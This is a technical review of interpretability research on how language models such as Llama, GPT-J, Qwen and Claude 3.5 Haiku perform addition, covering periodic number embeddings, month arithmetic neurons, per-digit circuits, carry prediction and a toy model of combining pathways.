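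A strong period in the embeddings doesn't guarantee that a model can use the corresponding remainder. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The periods also appeared in models that aren't transformers, in older word embeddings such as GloVe, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

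In one of their mathematical examples, every number from 0 to 999 lies on a line at 5 times its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits. If B is 0.03, numbers ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43 and numbers ending in 9 between 45 and 48, so the last digit is easy to read. If B is 31, then 8 is at 40, 9 is at 45 and 18 is at 71, and numbers with different last digits are thoroughly mixed. The period-10 pattern is equally strong in both cases, but in the second no linear probe can identify the last digit more than about 11% of the time.

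Fu and colleagues found the same thing in real networks. They trained several models of up to about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested how well a linear probe could read the last digit from their embeddings. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored near 0 even though its period-10 pattern was stronger. So the spectrum of the embeddings, which several earlier studies used as evidence, can't show that a model has usable remainders. The filtering and patching experiments are more convincing because they changed the models' answers.

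Eight pretrained models, including GPT-2, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V3, passed the probe test almost perfectly for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, all of them scored near chance except DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84. At least one very large model therefore stores remainders that aren't obvious from decimal notation.

Fu and colleagues also changed the training text to find out where usable remainders come from. When they replaced the numbers in each passage with numbers from other passages, the transformer's score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. When they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency, the score fell to chance. The periodic pattern survived both changes. Models seem to learn usable remainders from the words and other numbers around each number, while the periodic pattern requires only how often each number occurs. The particular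 periods probably reflect decimal notation, since a model trained on base-15 addition learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead.

The model trained on the original text later learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on random numbers. This fits the idea that usable remainders help with addition, although the second model also could not learn anything else about numbers from context.

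During the transformer's pretraining, the strength of the periods and the probe scores for 2, 5 and 10 rose smoothly. Both were measured only in the embeddings. A model could store the last digit long before its later layers use it to add, so the smooth rise doesn't show that the last-digit pathway's contribution also grew gradually.

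## One addition mechanism for numbers, months and weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step in GPT-J that turns the circles for two numbers into the circles for their sum. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues located much of this step in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that don't look like addition, such as "What month is six months after August?"

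Language models represent the months as points on a circle, so Llama-3.1-8B might find the month six months after August by going around the circle. At 30 degrees per month, August is at 240 degrees, and adding 180 degrees gives 420, which is a full turn plus 60, or February. The model could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. The researchers conclude that it adds the numbers.

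The model's mistakes suggest that it adds months as ordinary numbers. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was always right when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, right 68% of the time when the sum was between 13 and 24, and right 31% of the time above that. If it were moving around a circle of months, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. This evidence isn't decisive, since questions about long offsets are probably also rarer in the training text.

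### Finding the directions that carry a month

Ordinary activation patching replaces the whole activation at a position, so it can't separate information about "August" from information about "six" once both are present at the end of the prompt. The researchers therefore used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information.

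They start with a hypothesis about the pieces, here a month, an offset and an answer. They run the model on two questions and replace only the part of the first question's activity that lies along the chosen directions. If h₁ is the activity on the first question, h₂ the activity on the second, and the columns of R are the directions, the new activity is

$$h = h_1 + R(R^{\top}h_2 - R^{\top}h_1)$$

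Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the answers change as the hypothesis predicts. Suppose the first question is about one month after July and the second about three months after January. Swapping the second question's month into the first should give February (one month after January), swapping in its offset should give October (three months after July), and swapping in its answer should give April. Interchange accuracy is the share of new question pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

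### The switch at layer 18

The researchers ran this search separately for months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums of numbers up to 100. In all four tasks, the changeover happened at the layer 18 MLP at the last position.

| Task | Starting month, day, hour or number, before the MLP | Offset or second number, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
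| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Interchange accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points after this MLP. The two numbers in a plain sum were already harder to separate before the MLP, so the model may process them differently beforehand.

The researchers also looked for the circle of months and found it at the month's own token. At the last position, it didn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had started to form the answer. The researchers searched only the five directions in which the activity varied most, so they could have missed a fainter circle.

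High interchange accuracy is partly due to the search, which picks directions because they make the hypothesis succeed. Patching between different tasks is a harder test because the researchers didn't train any directions for it.

### Swapping activity between months and sums

If the model turns months into numbers, its activity for "6+8=" should also work in a question about months. The researchers copied this activity into month questions at layer 18, using the directions they had found for the answers to the two tasks. The model then tended to answer February, whatever the original question was. It gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and its accuracy for months was about the same as on ordinary questions.

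In the other direction, patching activity from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model complete it with 14. Questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers, so March came out as either 3 or 15. At layer 18, then, the model has not yet reduced 15 to 3, which it would have done if it added by moving round a circle of 12. The patch never made the name of a month more likely.

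The researchers then used this method on questions the model had answered wrongly, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63% of these interventions, the model output the correct sum, 30 in this example. For many of its wrong answers, the model seems to have added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, such as 30 to June. The remaining 37% are not necessarily addition mistakes, because the patch often failed on other questions too.

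The patched activity also raised the probability of the number 100 above the correct answer. When the answer was 14, for example, 114 also became more likely, sometimes more likely than 14. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with months, but they didn't test this. The circles alone can't distinguish 14 from 114, because all their periods divide 100.

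Weekdays gave messier results, perhaps because they have no agreed first day. When the researchers patched weekdays into plain sums, the resulting numbers fit a week in which Monday is 5 rather than 1. In a later experiment, they got the most consistent results by treating Saturday as 0. The two numberings may be compatible, because if Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and 10 and 0 share a position on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. But the researchers chose both numberings after seeing how the model behaved, and they don't claim to understand how it numbers the days.

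### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons responsible, the researchers checked how much of each layer 18 neuron's output vector d lies along the directions for the answer:

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the whole vector lies along those directions and 0 if none of it does. With 16 directions out of 4,096, a random vector would score about 0.06. For plain sums, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP, scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers set by eye. These 28 included all the neurons above the threshold for months (16) and weekdays (15), and 25 of the 26 for hours.

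Ablation confirmed that the model uses them. The accuracies below cover offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 active in this MLP | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

Switching the neurons off also lowered accuracy on reworded questions, such as one about the time of a flight. But the model still did much better than chance without them, so other components must supply part of the answer. The list of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. When they were the only active neurons in the layer, most errors on plain sums came from pairs of large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

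### A remainder problem for each cluster

The activity of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls as the sum grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron writes to the circle with that period, so the neurons form six clusters. The clusters' output vectors are perpendicular to one another, which lets each cluster write its result without disturbing the others.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses 6+8 to explain what each period contributes. The period-2 cluster adds 0 and 0, because both numbers are even. On the period-5 circle, 6 is at 1 and 8 is at 3, which gives 4. On the period-10 circle, 6 and 8 give 14, which is also at 4. These results fit 4, 14 and 24. The period-20 circle separates 14 from 4 and 24, and the longer periods rule out numbers such as 34.

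Within a cluster, each neuron's output vector is like an arrow on the plane of its circle. The neuron's activation sets the arrow's length and whether it points forwards or backwards. The arrows add up to one that points roughly at the right remainder. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, and the combined arrow of the period-5 neurons points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

A neuron has to combine information about both numbers to fire at the right strength. In Llama's gated MLPs, it can do this by multiplying its responses to two patterns. In one period-5 neuron, the first response is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and the second is strong when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, as six and eleven do. The product is large only when both conditions hold, as in "six hours after 15:00". The lookup-table features in Claude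 3.5 Haiku also require a condition on each number.

For hours, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs this way, with one pattern for each. The other 11 use at least one pattern to read both inputs, and for ordinary addition all 28 neurons mix the two numbers. The step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate is therefore clearer for hours than for ordinary addition.

The same neurons fit both the heuristic and the rotation accounts of arithmetic. For example, a neuron that fires for sums spaced ten apart applies a partial rule about the last digit, and together with the rest of its cluster it also sets a position on a circle.

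When the researchers switched off only the two neurons in the period-2 cluster, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. This is expected if the period-2 circle, the shortest one, distinguishes neighbouring numbers.

### Steering with circles ten times too large

If the model reads the sum from these circles, changing the positions on them should change the month. The researchers trained probes on plain sums to find the circles at layer 18, then used them on questions about months, weekdays and hours. To make the model act as if the sum were n, they moved the activity on each circle of period T to

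$$\left(\alpha r\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \alpha r\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

where r is the original distance from the centre and α is a strength that they chose. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting n to 6 should give June.

Averaged over all the questions, the model's answers closely followed the chosen sum in all four tasks. But this required an α of 10, which put the activity ten times as far from the centre as normal. Even then, steering largely failed on "three months after January", though it worked for most targets on "seven months after January".

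Goodfire presents the steering as proof that the network uses these circles, but concedes in a footnote that enlarging them leaves the account incomplete. The experiment shows that the circles can influence the month when they are far larger than usual, but it doesn't show that they determine the month at their normal size. The patching between tasks is more convincing because it used activity of a normal size, though the patched directions may contain more than the circles.

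How the later layers turn 14 into February remains unexplained, and the researchers studied only this model and only questions that count forwards.

### Fine-tuning on month questions

In a follow-up study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about how training changes the mechanism. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on month questions with sums up to 24, then tested it on sums up to 96. They trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to one early MLP.

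The researchers trained one adapter in the ordinary way, on the correct months. They trained the other without any correct answers, by adjusting the activity at layer 18 so that the starting month and the offset moved towards evenly spaced positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. They call this geometric supervision.

| Sum | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Geometric supervision |
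|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 24 (used in training) | 79.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| 25 to 48 | 22.9% | 78.0% | 66.9% |
| 49 to 96 | 27.4% | 58.6% | 67.9% |
| All | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |

These are the best adapters of each kind. When the researchers instead chose adapters by their accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, the two kinds still did equally well, both averaging 62.8% overall.

The choice of circles matters. The same training lowered accuracy to 28.4% when it used randomly chosen planes, but raised it to 60.5% with evenly spaced points on a straight line and to 63.0% with only the period-2 circle. That circle encodes only whether a number is odd or even, which can't determine a month, so training on it must have improved other parts of the representation too.

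Both kinds of training brought the existing circles for the sum closer to ideal circles. At layer 18, ordinary fine-tuning raised the fit (R²) by an average of 0.23 for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and by about 0.04 for other periods. Ordinary fine-tuning did not train the circles directly, so this is good evidence that training on answers can strengthen a mechanism the model already has instead of building a new one for months.

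It is much weaker evidence about whether the balance between pathways shifts, because Todd and colleagues compared the model before and after 200 training steps, and pretraining had already produced the circles. A sharper circle also doesn't necessarily contribute more to the answer.

One of their experiments shows why sharpness is a poor substitute for measuring pathway weight. They copied the positions on the supervised circles from a fine-tuned model into the original one, and accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. The gain may be small partly because those circles represent the starting month and the offset, which the model has largely finished using by the end of layer 18. They didn't copy the sharper circles for the sum, so the experiment can't show whether those matter.

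Copying the 16 directions that differed most between the two models raised accuracy to 65.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.9% with geometric supervision. These directions mainly carried the sum. Accuracy stayed above 60% when Todd and colleagues replaced the activity along them with its average over all questions with the same sum, but it was far lower when they used averages over questions with the same offset or the same starting month.

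This complicates the earlier explanation that the model adds correctly and fails only to convert 30 to June. If that were right, training the layers after the addition should help most. But adapters in layers up to 14 corrected nearly all the errors on sums from 25 to 36, while adapters in later layers barely helped. Fine-tuning all the parameters in layers 16 to 31 gave perfect accuracy on the training sums but 57.3% on sums from 25 to 48, compared with 76.7% for layers 0 to 15. These results may still fit the explanation if the original model's representation of 30 is clear enough to complete a plain sum but too noisy for the later layers to convert reliably into a month.

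## Separate circuits for each digit, and the problem of the carry

In both 31+52 and 36+59, the tens digits are 3 and 5. But 31+52 is 83, while 36+59 is 95, because 6+9 makes 15 and the 1 carries into the tens. A pathway that uses only the tens digits gives the same tens digit for both answers, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

People avoid this problem by adding from the right, so they know the carry before they reach the tens. A language model that splits numbers into digits has to produce the 9 in 95 before the 5, while a model with a single token for 95 has to determine both digits in one forward pass.

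A model needs a carry only if it adds each column separately. Some mechanisms work without one, including the size paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the circle of period 100.

### Reading digits from the residual stream

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tested whether Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B represent each digit of a number separately. They gave the models each number up to 2,000 and trained one probe per digit place. Each probe maps its digit to one of ten positions on a circle, so the tens probe should give position 7 for 375.

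From layer 3 up, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20%. A probe that had to place the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions succeeded less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so this failure doesn't mean the models lack information about size.

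The probes also can't establish that the models store digits separately. On a circle of period 100, the numbers from 30 to 39 occupy one tenth of the circle, so a probe could find the tens digit by checking which tenth a number falls in.

Levy and Geva report that for 132+238+324+139, which is 833, wrong answers such as 633 or 823 are more likely than 831 or 834. When Llama-3-8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit. Asked to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit, it was right 94% of the time when the units differed and 92% when the hundreds differed, although a model that compared sizes should find the hundreds much easier.

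Levy and Geva then moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3, which should turn 375 into 325. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", Llama-3-8B gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. Editing the number's value along a straight line worked in less than 1% of cases. The digit circles therefore influence the output, but the model probably has other representations of the number.

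### Changing one digit of an answer

A model could store digits separately and still add the numbers as wholes. *Modular Arithmetic* looks for groups of MLP neurons that each produce one digit of the answer, to test whether the model also adds the digits separately.

The researchers grouped 1,000 additions by the digits being added in each column. For example, 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 are in the same group for the units column because they all have 7+1 there. The researchers then gave every neuron a Fisher score for each column. The score is high when the neuron's activity differs a lot between groups but little within them. Neurons that scored above a threshold formed the circuit for that column.

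To test the circuits, the researchers gave the model 347+231 (578) and 261+512 (773), then copied the activity of the units circuit from the second sum into the first. If the circuit handles only the units, the answer should change from 578 to 573. The table gives the share of 200 such pairs in which the model's answer changed exactly as predicted.

| Model | Addition: units, tens, hundreds | Subtraction: units, tens, hundreds |
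|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51%, 33%, 68.5% | 49%, 19.5%, 51% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24%, 15%, 33.5% | 20.5%, 7.5%, 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44%, 54%, 51.5% | 64%, 53%, 54.5% |

All three models have single tokens for three-digit numbers, so tokenization alone can't explain why the digits have separate circuits. But the separation is incomplete. When the researchers swapped the units circuit in Llama-3-8B, the probability of the predicted answer rose by 31 points, but the probability of the answer with both the tens and units digits of the other sum also rose, by 11 points. In OLMo 2, swapping the units circuit sometimes changed the hundreds digit instead. The figures are for the best of seven thresholds, and the effects in the largest model are weak.

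On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama-3-8B belonged to one of the digit circuits, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5% per late layer. The top 100 neurons for each digit overlapped by 9 to 20% between addition and subtraction, far less than in Nikankin and colleagues' lists. The different selection methods may explain this, since a neuron can distinguish well between problems without having much effect on the answer.

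The researchers also looked at 20 high-scoring neurons per circuit in each layer. The units circuit included a neuron that fires for even answers, and the hundreds circuit included one that fires for answers from 900 to 999. These examples support the idea that Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics are parts of these circuits, but the researchers inspected only a small sample by eye.

Gemma 2 9B, which produces one digit at a time, is arranged differently. While it computes the first digit of a three-digit answer, the hundreds circuit takes up 70 to 90% of the MLP neurons from layer 28 to the end. The tens circuit is large only in layers 28 to 31, and there is no units circuit. We would expect this if the model uses the tens to detect a carry but does not use the units.

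All these experiments used sums without carries. In another test on Llama-3-8B, the researchers took the units circuit from 347+415, where 7+5 makes 12, and copied it into 347+231. If the circuit also transmitted the carry, the answer should be 582. The model favoured answers like 572, with the new last digit but no carry. When they swapped the tens circuit, the model again favoured the answer without the carry, 528 over 628.

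The researchers conclude that a separate mechanism handles the carry. That is plausible, but they chose the neurons using only sums without carries, so their method would easily miss neurons that respond mainly to a carry. The experiment shows that these circuits don't pass a carry to one another, but it doesn't show where the model computes the carry.

### Looking one digit ahead

Three of the same researchers had already studied how models predict carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that a model producing a digit looks at the column to its right and no further. If t is the sum of the digits in that column and m is the largest carry that could enter it, the rule gives two candidates for the carry,

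$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t+m}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the candidates differ, the rule picks one at random. With two numbers, m is 1.

For 147+293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the column carries a 1 to the hundreds with or without a carry from the units. The first digit is therefore 1+2+1 = 4, which is correct (the sum is 440). For 147+255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the column carries a 1 only if it receives one from the units, and the rule leaves both 3 and 4 as possible first digits. The units add up to 12, which sends a carry through the tens to the hundreds, so the answer is 402.

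Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both produce one digit at a time, with 100 problems of each kind.

| Kind of sum | Example | First digit right, Mistral-7B | First digit right, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't add up to 9 | 231+124 | 100% | 100% |
| Units carry stops at the tens | 236+125 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens carry into the hundreds | 252+163 | 100% | 99% |
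| Units carry passes through the tens | 246+155 | 77% | 81% |
| No carry, tens add up to 9 | 256+142 | 71% | 86% |

The rule correctly identifies the hard sums, but it predicts 50% accuracy on them. The models did clearly better, so they must use some information about the units digits.

The main prediction is also less exact than it looks. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6 to 98.0% they measured. But they treated all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. A sum of 9 is the most common, produced by 10 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the rule should be right only 95% of the time.

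Adding more numbers makes larger carries possible, and a single column is less often enough to determine them. In 186+261+198+256, the tens digits add up to 28, and the carry into them could be anything from 0 to 3. The carry into the hundreds could therefore be 2 or 3, and the rule can't determine which. The correct carry is 3, which gives 901. The researchers calculated that the rule's accuracy on the first digit falls to 87.8% for four numbers and 54% for eleven. When the prompt included a solved example, the models' measured accuracy followed this decline fairly well, though it was somewhat lower than predicted for eight or more numbers.

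Carries can't be the only reason these models fail at long sums. Without a solved example, Gemma-7B got 37.6% of four-number sums right and Mistral-7B got 41.7%. They got the last digit right only 58.3% and 64.0% of the time, respectively, although no carry enters the last column.

Llama-3-8B got every three-digit sum in the two hard groups right. It has to produce all three digits in one token, so it can evidently resolve a carry that passes through several columns within a token. It has difficulty with carries between tokens. In 111,382+111,634, the first token of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, and accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums of this kind. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that models rely on the same one-digit lookahead however they tokenize numbers. It would be more exact to say that Llama-3-8B uses only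 one digit beyond the token it is producing.

They also trained linear probes on the activity of Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B just before the first digit. The tens digit of the answer was much easier to read than the units digit, which the probes identified less than 24% of the time at every layer. These results may understate what the models have computed, since *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes did poorly on three-digit arithmetic where circular probes recovered the model's output accurately.

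### The carry as an estimate

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation that could account for the better-than-chance results. They studied Qwen3-4B, another model that produces single digits, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They call this quantity the carry potential:

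$$\Phi = \frac{t_1}{10} + \frac{t_2}{100} + \frac{t_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

Here t₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, t₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the true carry. For the first digit of 147+293, Φ is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, which is safely between 1 and 2. For 147+255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so a small error in the estimate could push it below 1 and lose the carry.

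If the estimate contains random noise, errors should cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and Wen and colleagues found that they do. A curve based on noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors.

The accounts make different predictions for sums such as 140+250 and 147+252, whose tens digits add up to 9. The lookahead rule predicts 50% accuracy on the first digit of both. With Qwen's noise level, the error rate should instead be about 2% for 140+250, where Φ is 0.90, and 42% for 147+252, where Φ is 0.99. Averaged over random three-digit sums whose tens digits add up to 9, the same noise would give an accuracy of about 76% without a carry from the units and 69% with one. These figures are much closer than 50% to the 71 to 86% that Baeumel and colleagues measured, even though the noise level comes from a different model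 and longer sums.

Wen and colleagues also used separate probes to read the column sum and the carry from the last layer. These were 98.6% and 96.8% accurate, respectively, on balanced test sets. When they rebuilt the model's digits from the probes' estimates, 86.7% were right. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the estimated column sum raised it only to 90.5%. The probes therefore read the carry less reliably than the column sum.

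Their causal evidence is less convincing. Pushing the activity towards a higher carry changed the digit, and a smaller push was enough when Φ was near a whole number. But they did this at the last layer, where moving from the average activity for a 4 to the average for a 5 would raise the logit of 5 whether or not the model had used a carry. Qwen may not be the only model with a graded carry, since *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication model that encodes carries as angles. Nearly all of that model's remaining errors are off by one.

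### The order in which information appears

If Llama-3-8B added column by column, the carries should appear before the finished answer. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes at the last position of every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Information | When it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Form of the sum (larger number first, smaller first, or both the same) | Nearly 100% by layer 14 |
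| Whether each column produces a carry | Rises from layer 14, nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| The sum, among ten neighbouring values such as 500 to 509 | Rises sharply around layer 16, nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | High and stable after about layer 28 |
| The correct answer as top prediction (logit lens) | First happens between layers 23 and 31, most often at 30 |

The carries and the sum first become readable to probes at about the same depth, so the order in which they appear doesn't show that the model uses the carries to compute the sum. Yan acknowledges that probes can't determine whether it does.

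The late appearance of the digits is odd, since a probe that can tell 503 from 508 has in effect identified the last digit. The amount of training data may explain part of the gap, because Yan had 4,000 problems for each range of sums but only 1,000 for the digits. The digit probes also had to work across the whole range of answers rather than among ten neighbouring answers. *Modular Arithmetic* found that swapping activity in layers 15 to 24 was enough to change single digits, and that including layers up to 28 made little difference. So the model probably has usable information about the digits well before layer 28.

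### Editing a digit at the last token

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan's 2026 study, goes beyond probes by changing the answer after attention is no longer needed. Patching the last position's activity from one sum into another always carried the answer over from about layer 17 onward, and never did before that. Switching attention off gave nearly the same boundary. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that, across a range of mental arithmetic tasks, a few middle layers move information to the last token, where the calculation happens.

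Yan then tried to edit single digits at that position. To change 423 into 453, Yan needed one direction in the residual stream for "the tens digit is 2" and another for "the tens digit is 5". Each direction is the average activity on sums with that tens digit minus the average on sums with other tens digits. Subtracting some of the first direction and adding some of the second should change the 2 to a 5 without changing the 4 or the 3.

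The edit worked when Yan had found the directions using only sums with the same hundreds digit, here 4. Directions from sums with a different hundreds digit mostly failed. Similarly, the directions for the units digit depended on the tens digit. But the sets of directions had nearly the same shape, and rotating one set to match the other made most of the edits work again. A random rotation, or a rotation fitted to the wrong digit, did not.

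This finding qualifies the account of independent circuits in *Modular Arithmetic*. Different neurons may produce the tens and the hundreds, but they don't write to fully separate places, because the effect of changing one digit depends on the digit to its left. This dependence grows in later layers. For the sums of the units digits, the average similarity between directions from different contexts (1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28.

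A circle of period 100 would produce this kind of dependence. On such a circle, the direction from 72 to 75 is the direction from 42 to 45 rotated by 108 degrees. The rotations Yan found could therefore come from the circles that other researchers found in the Llama models. The late layers would then contain a mixture of digits and whole numbers on circles. Yan's edits can't distinguish this from separate digit codes that rotate for some other reason. The edits also depend somewhat on the prompt, since directions learned from one wording worked about as well for two paraphrases but much worse for a third.

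## How the partial answers combine

For 36+59, a last-digit pathway can work out that the answer ends in 5, which doesn't settle whether it is 85 or 95. A size pathway can estimate that the answer is near 92, but not precisely enough to distinguish 92 from 95. Combining the two gives 95, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, the correct answer is the number with that last digit closest to the estimate. Here 95 is 3 away from the estimate, and the next closest candidate, 85, is 7 away.

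The errors in the two operands must add up to less than 5. Rounding 36 and 59 to the nearest ten would give 40 + 60 = 100, which is exactly halfway between 95 and 105, the two nearest numbers ending in 5. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 5 is always precise enough, because each whole number is off by at most 2 and the sum by at most 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku has some features that are precise enough and some that are not. Taken literally, "about 40 plus about 50" gives 90, halfway between 85 and 95, while "about 36 plus about 60" gives 96, which is close enough to 95.

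GPT-J splits the problem in much the same way. Its circles with short periods give the last digit, while the circle with a period of 100 and the straight line give the rough size. The digit circuits in *Modular Arithmetic* are an exception because they need a carry instead of a size estimate.

### A toy model of 36+59

An invented model with only two pathways shows how their strengths affect the answer. It gives every candidate x from 0 to 198 the score

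$$S(x) = 3w_1\,[x \text{ ends in } 5] - w_2\,\frac{(x-92)^2}{50}$$

The bracket is 1 if x ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. The last-digit pathway has strength w₁, and the size pathway has strength w₂. These are absolute strengths, whereas a pathway's weight is its share of the total and so depends on both.

With both strengths at 1, 95 scores 2.82, 85 scores 2.02 and 92 scores 0. With w₂ at 2, 95 scores 2.64 and 85 scores 1.04. Treating the scores as logits gives these probabilities:

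| w₁ (last digit) | w₂ (size) | Top answer | 95 | 85 | All numbers not ending in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95 | 46% | 21% | 31% |
| 1 | 2 | 95 | 56% | 11% | 32% |
| 2 | 1 | 95 | 65% | 29% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 95 | 81% | 16% | 2% |
| 0 | 1 | 92 | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | All numbers ending in 5 tie | 3% | 3% | 31% |

Doubling the strength of the size pathway roughly halves the probability of 85, but hardly changes the total probability of numbers with the wrong last digit. Doubling the last-digit pathway's strength nearly eliminates those numbers, but makes 85 more likely, because 85 also ends in 5. Weakening the size pathway should therefore cause more errors of exactly 10, and weakening the last-digit pathway should cause more answers that are close but have the wrong last digit.

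Real models make both kinds of error. Zhou and colleagues made GPT-2-XL miss by amounts such as 10 or 50 by filtering out the MLPs' long-period components, and produced near misses by filtering out attention's short-period components. GPT-J's wrong answers are mostly off by exactly 10, and are more often too low than too high. The toy model also favors low answers, with 85 at 21% and 105 at 2%, because its size estimate is below the true answer. GPT-J's logits are biased towards smaller numbers, which would have a similar effect.

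It is hard to infer the two strengths from the top answer alone. In the toy model, 95 remains the top answer whenever w₂ is above zero and w₁ is more than 0.06 times w₂, so accuracy could stay at 100% even if the balance between the pathways changed greatly. The probabilities of the wrong answers would show the change much earlier.

Giving a pathway more weight doesn't help if its estimate favors the wrong answer. If the size estimate were 89 instead of 92, 85 would beat 95 by 0.4 times w₂, and strengthening the size pathway would only increase the wrong answer's lead. A pathway's accuracy and its weight therefore need separate measurements.

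The pathway weight also depends on which wrong answer the correct one is compared with. With both strengths at 1, 95 leads 85 by 0.80, and all of that lead comes from the size pathway. 95 leads 94 by 2.90. The last-digit pathway contributes 3.00 of this and the size pathway contributes -0.10, because 94 is closer to 92 than 95 is. So the size pathway's weight is 100% in the first comparison and slightly negative in the second. Two studies could disagree about a pathway's weight simply because they used different wrong answers.

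### Adding logits or feeding a later step

In the toy model, each pathway adds directly to the logits without affecting the other. But a pathway can also provide input to another step. Suppose a feature receives 1 from the last-digit path and 1 from the size path, and adds 4 to the logit of 95 only when its total input exceeds 1.5. Silencing either path then removes the whole 4, whereas in the toy model it removes only what that path added.

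To tell these cases apart, researchers compare a component's direct effect on the logits with its total effect, which also includes its effects through later layers. Most of the models combine their partial answers in both ways.

| Model and task | What adds to the logits directly | What feeds a later step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, later years | The last few MLPs | The layer 8 MLP, which works mostly through later MLPs |
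| Llama-3-8B, four operations | Direct heuristics | Indirect heuristics, which describe one operand |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 36+59 | Lookup-table features, sum features and others | Last-digit and size paths, which meet in features for sums ending in 95 |
| GPT-J, addition | Late MLPs and a few late heads | Layers 14 to 18, which build the helix for the sum |
| Llama-3.1-8B, months | Not established for the 28 addition neurons | The sum, such as 14, which later layers turn into February |

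Month arithmetic is the clearest case of one step feeding another, because the result at layer 18 is still a number, as the patching in *Arithmetic in the Wild* showed. The clusters of neurons that produce this number work in parallel, but they add their results on separate circles rather than at the output.

The additive part is easiest to see in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that neurons in its late layers whose input repeats with a certain period often raise and lower the logits with the same period. They also found many neurons whose effect on the logits had a period of 200, and suggest that these may separate answers below 100 from those above it, which the circle of period 100 can't do.

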